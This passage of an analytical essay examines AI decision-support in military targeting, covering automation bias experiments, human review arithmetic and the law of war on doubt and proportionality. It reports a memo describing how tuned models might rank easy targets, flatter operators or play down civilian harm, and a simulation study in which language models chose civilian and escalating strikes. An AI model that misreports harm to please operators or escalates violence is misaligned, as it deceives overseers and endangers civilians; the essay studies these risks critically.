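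Assumptions enter a language model's output through the request as well as through training. If a staff officer asks a model to rank twelve sites by strategic importance, the request implies that all twelve are military. If one is a school, the model may object, but it may also rank it with the rest. The request doesn't define importance either, so the ranking depends on what the model learned from its training texts and later tuning, and there is no table of values for anyone to inspect. Summaries can also introduce assumptions. If five reports repeat one informant's story, a summary can present them as five separate sources.

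A request to draft the justification for striking a warehouse assumes that the strike is justified. The model will tend to gather evidence that supports the strike, and the draft may read just as smoothly when that evidence is thin. An officer could improve on this by first asking whether the warehouse is a military objective and then asking for the best case against attacking it, but both answers would still come from the same reports and the same model.

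In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways in which such a system could end up pursuing something other than what its operators want. Tuning might reward it for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, so that it ranks minor targets above important ones. If its developers reward it for agreeing with existing doctrine, it may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. It might also give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with advanced models and that they could plausibly affect military systems, but they don't show that this has happened in war.

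Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, directly tested how language models choose targets. He ran 90 simulated crises in which models acted for the countries involved and chose actions over several turns. He compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and set the crises in three regions to look for regional bias.

He counted how often the models chose to attack civilian objects and, separately, "dual-use" objects such as power stations. The law of war has no dual-use category, because an object either is a military objective or isn't, but lawyers argue about these cases. He also gave attacks a simulated civilian casualty value, modeled on an American planning estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill. If that estimate exceeds a set limit, the defense secretary or the president decides whether to strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq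 the limit was 30.

All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. Their average casualty values were 28.4 and 17.6, respectively. The average casualty value also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The models behind these numbers were general-purpose versions without military tuning, and all three are old by the standards of late 2026. The casualty values measure which kinds of attack the models preferred, and human players might also choose harsher attacks as a crisis worsens. Drinkall says that he is not comparing the models with correct answers, and that his results don't predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models also acted without an officer approving each choice, so the results are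 best read as a sample of the recommendations an officer might receive.

The gap between models is still informative. Probably none of the three developers wrote down how many civilian casualties a model should accept in a war game, yet the models behaved as though they had very different limits. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for deployment means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. A defence ministry could make that choice unknowingly by buying the model that summarises documents best. The rise over time suggests another hazard, since early recommendations that an officer found restrained would have been a poor guide to the later ones.

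The evidence from 2026 is thinner. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that advanced language models were strongly biased towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises when time was short, but they give no figures. If this bias carries over to targeting, it would be a problem, because armed forces want these models mostly for use when time is short.

### Human analysts make assumptions too

Analysts inferred membership from travel and contacts long before AI. The ICRC's report cites a French drone operator's testimony about strikes in the Sahel as an example of the same layered assumptions in analysis done without a computer. In December 2008, decision makers mistook oxygen tanks that civilians in Gaza were carrying for rockets, without software suggesting it, and approved an airstrike on them.

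The ICRC's report answers that human reasoning is not computation, because people apply logic, moral judgement and an understanding of context, while software can offer only a mathematical approximation of these. This answer is weak on its own. A tired analyst working through a checklist isn't using much moral judgement, and people misread the context in the oxygen tank case. A written rule in a program may even be better than an analyst's hunch because, unlike the hunch, people can inspect it.

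An analyst can answer a commander's questions and can also reject an assumption that doesn't fit, without being told to. An analyst who learns that half the families in a district have lost their phones will probably stop treating a new number as suspicious. A model will keep treating it as suspicious until somebody notices and retrains the model.

An assumption that a model has learned and nobody has identified is harder to question than an analyst's, because there is no one to ask about it. A language model can be prompted to give reasons for a ranking, but those reasons may be made up. The number of assumptions also matters. An officer who takes over a target from five colleagues can rely partly on their having questioned one another, but she can't assume that five linked programs have checked one another's assumptions.

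Hawijah remains the hardest case for anyone who prefers human judgment to software, since people knew what the model left out and what the factory made, and the strike still went ahead. Software could have helped, because a single written rule blocking the program's estimate whenever the target stores explosives would have forced someone to think about the nearby houses.

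## What a person can do with an uncertain recommendation

The strike at Hawijah went ahead even though warning signs were available, so telling an approver about uncertainty and assumptions may not be enough. The approver also has to refuse, or look again, when the information warrants it. Researchers have tested how well soldiers, cadets, air traffic operators and members of the public do this, mostly in simulations, with mixed results.

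### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead an officer to make two kinds of error. Psychologists call it an error of commission if she approves a strike on a water tanker because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission if she overlooks a real launcher because the software didn't flag it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours following it. It often starts after people see the machine make a mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system that had failed, even though it was normally very reliable.

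One mistake is usually weak evidence that targeting software is unreliable. If software labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time, an officer who goes through 20 labels has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). If she stops using the software after that error, she is reacting to something she should have expected. A glaring mistake can still be useful if it shows her which objects the software can't handle, such as vehicles under snow. She can then distrust those labels and keep using the others.

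*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half of the errors, so 5% get through. An improved version is wrong only 2% of the time, but its user has stopped looking hard and catches a tenth of the errors, so 1.8% get through. The new version is safer overall, but the user contributes much less to that safety. A ministry could truthfully report fewer mistakes while its approvers were losing control, in the sense used in the four-step argument.

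### Two kinds of error in air defence

Air defence crews have worked with automated identification since the 1980s, and their record contains both over-reliance and distrust.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew were under extreme stress and rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. That explanation may be too simple, because Holland Michel counts confusing displays among the causes, and a crew can hardly distrust a conclusion they can't easily see.

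Patriot missile crews relied too much on automation during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Patriot's tracking and its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

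A soldier who follows that practice may have no personal bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who set them are responsible. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little good unless they were also allowed to act on their doubts.

Some ships carry automated guns, such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, as a last defence against missiles. A sailor has to activate the gun, which then engages whatever matches preset limits on speed and angle of approach. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that this can include friendly targets. Someone supervises the gun and can disable it, but people exercise most of their judgement when they set the limits and decide when to switch it on.

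Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, generalises from this history in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). Citing her 2021 study of air defence with Tom Watts, she argues that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", someone whose presence reassures the public without affecting the decision. Armed forces tend to give each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Bode argues that this division creates new weaknesses, such as people's well-documented difficulty in staying vigilant. She also reports evidence that people defer to machines more when they are under pressure and stress, as they are in war.

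Three shootdowns can't show how often crews make these errors, because investigators study disasters rather than the occasions when a crew correctly overrules a system or correctly leaves it alone. Air defence crews also have only minutes or seconds to decide and may fear for their own lives, while a staff planning tomorrow's strike on a truck usually has more time and less to fear. Still, the cases rule out a general order to trust the machine more, or less, as a remedy for both kinds of error. An order to trust it less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner, which an order to trust it more might have saved.

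### Experiments on taking advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they looked at a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

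How often people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

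Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer her own answer. A trained imagery analyst's own answer is more likely to be right, so she has much more to lose by deferring.

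Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

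Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An approver needs to be able to use information about reliability as the cadets did, but the information couldn't help them here because the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one.

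Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Civilians rejected good advice in about 45% of the counted rounds, and cadets in about 44%. This conclusion is much less secure, because the cadets' total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the reported total is 516. Since cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, many of the supposed rejections were probably cadets keeping an answer that was already correct.

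Several things limit how far these results apply to combat. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, no lives depended on their answers, and the survey took about 12 minutes, too short for boredom or misplaced confidence to build up. The most important difference may be that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using a targeting system usually sees the label first. She has no earlier judgement of her own to defend, so the experiments probably understate how readily she would accept the label.

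### When the screen shows the uncertainty

Most of the military experiments on displays distinguish effects on sensitivity from effects on the decision criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell hostile from friendly, and the decision criterion is how much evidence they need before calling something hostile. If an officer lowers her criterion, she calls more vehicles hostile, so she catches more launchers but also hits more tankers. She can catch more launchers without hitting more tankers only if her sensitivity improves.

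In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) gave 22 experienced air traffic operators a few minutes to identify and prioritise unknown objects in an air defence task. Half of them saw the uncertainty in the sensor data, shown as thicker lines, shaded circles around each possible position and a quality score between 0 and 1. These operators needed fewer attempts than the others to reach a final identification, took no longer and reported no extra workload. But they were no more accurate, and they called more objects hostile or suspect. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they can see the uncertainty.

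Assuming the worst may be reasonable for someone defending a ship, who could die if she misses an attacker. But if staff choosing what to bomb did the same, they would treat doubt about a truck as a reason to strike it. The study had only about 11 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

A US Army experiment found a more worrying change. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports results from 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers who took part in virtual reality. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide whether it was friend or enemy while watching nearby windows for civilians. Software always drew a box around the figure, and in some blocks of trials it also showed a threat estimate above the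 box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots.

The estimates did not reduce errors overall. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. When they called a distant figure in unmixed camouflage an enemy, they were wrong about 18% of the time. With the dots, they were wrong 33% of the time, and they stayed cautious only about figures that started closer, where they could rely on their eyes.

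The researchers had designed the estimate to become more accurate as the figure approached, so it was least reliable at long range. Soldiers relied on it most there, even though the display showed its uncertainty. With so few soldiers, the margins of error are wide, and the ranges for 18% and 33% overlap. A coding error also delayed the distant figures by about a second. Soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, so the result may apply better to an infantryman using a headset than to a staff officer reading a file.

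Other aids do improve sensitivity. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers had to find and identify simulated people by day and at night, with and without software that highlighted them. The soldiers detected more targets with the software, especially at night, and were better at identifying the people it highlighted.

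The researchers also biased the software, so that it was more likely to highlight hostile figures in some conditions and friendly ones in others. The soldiers' criterion shifted with the bias, though by less than would have been ideal. Some shift is sensible because, if software mostly highlights enemies, a highlighted figure is more likely to be an enemy, and a soldier can reasonably ask for slightly less additional evidence.

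Reiner and colleagues concluded that telling operators about a known bias might help them. Hollands later told Motherboard, for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They may have used the information well or deferred to the software more, and his remark doesn't show which. Any benefit also depends on the bias staying the same. Soldiers who have learned that a highlighted figure is usually hostile would still expect this in a town where most highlighted figures are farmers.

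*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which showing uncertainty improved people's performance at locating a submarine and identifying radar contacts, both of which it describes as spatial tasks. Such displays may have helped because a sonar operator, for example, can use a shaded area on a chart to decide where to search next. An officer can't use "Launcher, 74%" to choose a next step in the same way.

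How a display shows uncertainty also matters, and more information can be worse. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective than static ones. In one target identification task, people did worse with a symbol for uncertainty plus written confidence than with the symbol alone, perhaps because of overload. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) reports a small test with a tactical map, in which users understood the situation best when probabilities were always visible as labels, and less well when they had to hover over a dot to read them. These findings are consistent with the idea that people do best with one plain indication that is always visible. However, the 2025 test measured users' understanding of the situation, which is only part of deciding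 well.

### Five thousand targets a day

Participants in these experiments looked at one object at a time. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media in *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven now draws on more than 179 data feeds and can process 5,000 targets a day, up from around 1,000 before it included language models. These figures are the software's capacity, not the number of strikes, and many of the targets may never reach a commander.

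The table gives the number of eight-hour shifts a full review would take each day if one person reviewed each target and no one took breaks.

| Time spent on each target | Shifts for 1,000 targets | Shifts for 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 52 |
| 20 minutes | 42 | 208 |

An officer with 20 minutes might have time to watch the footage, check the date of a database entry and ask an analyst one question, while one minute is enough to read the label and look at a picture. Some of the reviews reported from Gaza took less than a minute. If all 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps cell described earlier did nothing but review for a whole eight-hour shift, they would have 9,600 minutes, or just under 2 minutes for each of 5,000 targets.

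A headquarters could have software rank the targets and have people review only the top 500, which would take about 21 shifts at 20 minutes per target. People near the other 4,500 would be safe as long as nobody struck those targets. But the targets at the top of the list are there because they have the highest scores, and in the Air Force test the scores stayed high when the program was wrong. Reviewers who work down the list in order would also be relying on the software's ranking of which targets matter most, so they would miss a launcher ranked 501st.

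Manson also described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one man's experience, and it doesn't show that he accepted any target wrongly. His change of mind may have been justified if most of the targets were sound. The more serious problem is that neither he nor his commander had any way to find out whether they were.

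### Measuring whether review does anything

A commander could find out by counting how many correct and incorrect flags a reviewer approves. The detector that surveyed 10,000 vehicles produced 288 flags, of which 90 were correct. The table shows how many of each kind different reviewers would approve.

| Reviewer | Right flags approved | Wrong flags approved | Share of approved flags that are right |
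|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Rejects 10% at random | 81 | 178 | 31% |
| Rejects 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones | 86 | 139 | 38% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong flags and 50% of right ones | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Rejects 95% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones | 86 | 10 | 90% |

Rejecting flags at random again has no effect on accuracy. The reviewer who reaches 38% accuracy spares 59 civilian vehicles while wrongly rejecting four or five military ones, but most of the vehicles she approves are still civilian. If a commander wants nine in ten approved flags to be right, a reviewer who rejects 5% of the right flags has to reject about 95% of the wrong ones. Nothing in the experiments suggests that people can do that from a label and a quick look.

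A single number captures the difference. Divide the share of right flags that a reviewer approves by the share of wrong flags that she approves:

value of review = share of right flags approved ÷ share of wrong flags approved

A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a flag is right by this factor. It is 1 for the random reviewer (0.9 ÷ 0.9) and about 1.4 for the reviewer who reaches 38% (0.95 ÷ 0.70). The detector itself multiplied the odds by 45. A reviewer with a factor of 1 adds only delay, and one with a factor below 1 makes the list worse. The reviewer who rejects half of the right flags has a factor of 2.5, but she lets 45 military vehicles go. The factor doesn't determine how many launchers a commander should be willing to miss, so it needs to appear alongside the shares of right and wrong flags that the reviewer approves.

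Armed forces could measure both shares in an exercise like the one suggested earlier, provided the organisers know which nominations are sound and which are false. They would need many of each, because a reviewer who rejects 15 of 50 false nominations could plausibly have a true rejection rate anywhere from 19% to 44%. The organisers should also give the same footage to reviewers who never see the software's label. If those reviewers catch more of the false nominations, the label is making the others more likely to agree with it.

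Reviewers in an exercise know they are being tested and will look harder than usual. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags during ordinary work. A headquarters could similarly add false nominations to its daily queue, but it would need a reliable way to remove them before anybody fired.

The method also requires a right answer. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff points out that an operator can check the label "tank" against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work or what an enemy intends. Even the result doesn't show whether a plan was a good choice, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on spurious correlations. Pfaff argues that trust in such outputs comes to depend almost entirely on how well they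 match the user's experience. An officer who reviews a language model's ranking of targets may therefore approve what she already expected and question what surprises her, regardless of which is right.

### Training, second reviewers, delay and better displays

The West Point results give some hope for training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better performance, though they acknowledge that their design can't prove it. The AI part of that explanation is doubtful because, once they accounted for which group people belonged to, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have done better because of military training or selection, or because they took the aircraft identification task more seriously.

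The earlier survey also suggests that a little training could backfire, since people with a middling background switched most. A one-hour introduction to an impressive system might produce more users like them. People check less when a system never seems to fail, so training should probably cover the system's mistakes and let users practice finding them in the conditions they will face. This proposal follows from the evidence but still needs to be tested with soldiers.

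A second reviewer, like a second detector, helps if the two make independent errors. Suppose two people each reject 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones, and a strike needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, 81 right flags and 97 wrong ones get through, so 46% of approved flags are right, compared with 38% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer just confirms the first one's decisions, the figure stays at 38% and the headquarters has spent twice the time on review. The cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so a second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may well defer to it. The second reviewer should look at the footage without seeing either that approval or the software's label.

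The evidence on deliberate delay comes mostly from practice. The ICRC notes that armed forces have recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down before an attack, as a way to reduce civilian casualties, and it wants systems that leave users enough time to deliberate. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so they don't isolate the effect of time.

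Delay can help only if someone uses the time to learn more, for example by having the drone make a lower pass or by telephoning an officer who knows the village. Ten minutes make almost no difference to a strike planned within the 72-hour cycle, but they may allow a launcher that is about to drive off to escape. A commander needs to decide beforehand when she will accept that risk.

Displays have the most experimental evidence, and it gives little support to the idea that adding a percentage will fix the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Their own experiment suggests a simple way to do this. Participants had to answer before they received advice, so each had a judgement to compare with the machine's. Targeting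 software could likewise show the officer the unlabelled footage, ask what she sees, and reveal its label only after she has answered. If the label differed from her answer, she would have a specific reason to ask for another look.

If two people each spend 10 minutes on every target and look at the footage before they see the system's label, a team of 20 can review 480 targets in an eight-hour shift. That is less than a tenth of what Maven can process in a day.

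## How sure the law requires an attacker to be

A commander who wants to strike more targets than that has to spend less time on each, and the law of war limits how much she can reduce that time. The law lists things that people must do before an attack, but it sets no minimum number of minutes or percentage of certainty. Whether a quick look at a label is enough depends on how sure they have to be.

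### What an approver must decide

Before the officer approves a strike on the truck beside the warehouse, she must conclude that the truck is a military objective, because the rule of distinction forbids attackers to aim at civilians or civilian objects. Even if the truck is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality requires her to refuse the strike when the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates.

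The rule on precautions, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, governs how she reaches both judgements. It obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time.

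The duty to verify a target is therefore separate from the requirement to be sure about it. Suppose the officer is 95% sure that the truck is a launcher, and a drone could make a lower pass in four minutes. If the truck shows no sign of leaving or firing, she should wait for the pass, however confident she is. If it is about to fire at a town, waiting may not be feasible, and she may have to decide with the information she has.

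### When doubt protects a person or a building

Some doubt usually remains after checking. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether one is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

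Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, examine both rules in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). On their reading, Article 52(3) doesn't cover means of transport because they don't ordinarily serve only civilian purposes. The truck would then get no benefit of the doubt, but its driver and a school next door would.

Neither article defines doubt, and states don't apply them literally. If they did, a 1% chance that a man is a civilian would protect him, and hardly any attack could go ahead. Britain applies the articles only where there is "substantial doubt", and under Norway's military manual an attacker weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Michael Meier, a senior US Army adviser on the law of war, wrote in *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War, 2023) that no serious commentator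 thinks customary law protects a person whenever there is any doubt.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The protocol also applies mainly to wars between states, and no treaty extends the doubt rule to wars against armed groups. Where the protocol doesn't apply, states must follow customary law, the practices states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are well established as custom, but the doubt rule is not. Nasu and Watts call its status unsettled. They note that the ICRC's own study of customary law leaves it out of the main rules, with only a sympathetic mention in the commentary. Custom is hard to establish here because states rarely disclose how they choose targets or why they believe their choices are lawful.

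### The American reversal

Until 2023, the United States was the most prominent state to deny that the doubt rule was customary law. In its Law of War Manual, the Defense Department recognized "no legal presumption of civilian status", reasoning that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage enemies to hide among civilians.

In July 2023, the US Department of Defense's general counsel replaced that passage. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department describes the new passage as its view of customary law. Being a man of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. According to a footnote, the presumption doesn't bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. The department also stressed in its announcement that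 commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

Meier welcomed the change as a statement of what American forces already did. Nasu and Watts objected that the change goes further than the treaty, because the American presumption applies to everyone from the outset, while the treaty's rules apply only in cases of doubt. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that it could endanger both groups. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, thought the changes were significant but confusing to implement.

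The new wording fits awkwardly with target recommendation software. The manual requires an officer to presume that the driver is a civilian, but the software gives her a list that already labels him an enemy. The label counts as information, but whether it "indicates" anything depends on how often such labels are right. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, a flag was right 31% of the time, and an officer who knew that could hardly treat one flag as enough. If the software relied mostly on age and sex, a strike based only on its flag would violate the manual, but the officer would have no way of knowing.

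No later revision of this passage appears to have been published, but much has changed in the institutions around it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticised Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, the United States also skipped a meeting of an international group on civilian harm that it had co-founded. The Pentagon says it remains committed to mitigating such harm.

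The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

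### Why there is no percentage

Governments and lawyers describe the necessary degree of certainty in several ways, all of them in words.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "Doubt" | First Additional Protocol | A person's status, or the use of a normally civilian object |
| "Substantial doubt" | British reading of the protocol | The same questions |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Attacks on normally civilian objects in cases of doubt |
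| "Reasonable certainty" | American rules of engagement in Iraq, 2003 | Identifying a target |
| "Near certainty" | President Obama's 2013 policy on strikes outside active war zones | The target's presence, and the absence of civilian casualties |
| The reasonable commander | Court judgments and military doctrine | Proportionality |

"Near certainty" is the strictest of these, but it was a policy that a later president could relax, and the law of war doesn't require it. The reasonable commander test compares the person's judgment with what a competent officer would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test for proportionality.

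A little arithmetic shows why one figure wouldn't suit every attack. Let B be the benefit of destroying a real launcher, H the harm of destroying a civilian truck by mistake, and p the chance that the truck is a launcher. Attacking does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the break-even point is:

p = H ÷ (H + B)

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, the officer needs to be more than 90% sure; if it is 99 times as bad, she needs to be more than 99% sure. If the launcher is about to fire at a town, a correct strike may do as much good as a mistake would do harm, and the threshold falls to 50%. This resembles the weighing in the Norwegian manual. Such weighing would make a bad legal rule, though, because an officer could attack someone who was probably a civilian if the benefit of a correct strike was large enough.

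There is still a case for setting a numerical threshold. One commander may take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%, and neither would notice the disagreement. Software that flags targets also needs a threshold, so somebody has to choose one even if the law doesn't set it. If a military staff carried out 1,000 strikes on targets that each had a 90% chance of being lawful, about 100 strikes would hit people or objects it had no right to attack. A government that had to publish its threshold would have to justify accepting that many errors.

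The main difficulty with requiring a fixed figure is that most evidence doesn't come with a percentage. An officer who had to enter one would probably copy it from the screen, since there might be no other. Staff can also adjust the inputs until the software produces the output they need, as planners sometimes do with estimates of civilian harm. And an officer who had reached the required figure, say 90%, might stop looking and skip the drone's lower pass, although Article 57 would still require it.

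A percentage would be more useful as a minimum accuracy for the whole process than as a definition of doubt. An armed force could forbid strikes that rely on a type of flag unless tests in similar conditions had shown that such flags, after human review, were right at least, say, 95% of the time. The officer would still have to verify each target.

### What a 90% score leaves out

A score of 90% may not mean that 90% of such labels are right, as the Air Force test showed. Even if the software were perfectly calibrated and gave a man a 90% score for membership of an armed group, the officer would still need to know whether she could lawfully attack him.

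Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC holds that members of an armed group are targetable like soldiers only if their continuing role is to fight, which excludes its accountants and cooks. Some states, including the United States, take a broader view. Suppose 70% of the people whom the software correctly identifies as members have a fighting role, and there is a 90% chance that the man is in the building that the staff plans to hit. If these chances are independent, the probability that the strike will find a lawful target there is:

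0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

A state that considered every member a lawful target would leave out the 70% and get 81%. The software would display 90% in both cases, because better data about the man can't settle lawyers' disagreement about whom the law protects.

The score also doesn't cover everything that could make the attack unlawful. The man may be wounded or trying to surrender, in which case attackers may not target him even if he is known to be a fighter. The score contains no information about his neighbours either, so the officer must still consider proportionality.

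### Relying on one system

The ICRC says commanders must assess information from all available sources, and that decision-support software may help them do so. But it considers that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a military objective "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". It also holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves.

A soldier under fire may have to rely on his eyes alone, and an air defence crew may have only a radar track and a few seconds. The law allows for this because it requires only what is feasible. The ICRC's view is strongest for planned strikes, where there is usually time to consult another source. That source helps only if it doesn't repeat the software's errors.

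In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo warn against treating such software as a mere tool that leaves decisions to people. They argue that it increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit people's role in legally significant decisions or even exclude them. An officer can't verify a target the software left out, and she may not see the alternatives to one it included.

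Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by software, that harm no civilians. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understood the system and everyone just trusted its record, the outcome would not prove that they had met their legal obligations. This seems right, because the law judges a decision by what people knew and did beforehand. By the same reasoning, a strike that kills civilians isn't automatically unlawful. A reasonable commander may still take into account a record of accurate strikes in similar conditions.

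### Do numbers distort proportionality?

The officer who is satisfied that the truck is a launcher must then compare the military advantage with the likely harm to civilians, although the two have no common unit. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that software may reduce this judgement to a calculation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning it requires.

One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit on expected civilian deaths, which was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cutoff determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. But a commander whose estimate is 25 may feel that the strike has already passed the legal test. Killing 25 civilians could be plainly excessive if the target is one low-ranking fighter, while a larger number of deaths might not be if the strike stops a missile attack on a city.

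Dorsey accepts that such tools can also help to protect civilians. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, give examples in a 2024 article. Software could collect public information about where civilians are, recommend weapons that would harm fewer of them, or recognise the emblems on hospitals and ambulances. It could also map how a power station connects to a water supply, so that planners can foresee the effects of bombing it. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and better information makes more precautions feasible. Zhou and Greipl add that armed forces have largely neglected to develop software specifically to protect civilians.

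Both arguments can be right, because a number can improve a forecast of harm without determining whether the harm is excessive. It often helps to give the probabilities of different outcomes as well as the average. An estimate of three deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of 15. The average is three in both cases, but in the second the officer has a reason to find out whether the 15 people are there.

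Doubt about the target should also affect the comparison between military advantage and civilian harm. If a flagged truck has only a 31% chance of being military, the advantage an officer can reasonably anticipate from destroying it is less than a third of what it would be for a confirmed launcher. Planning software that treats the identification as certain will overstate that advantage.

### Does ignorance excuse?

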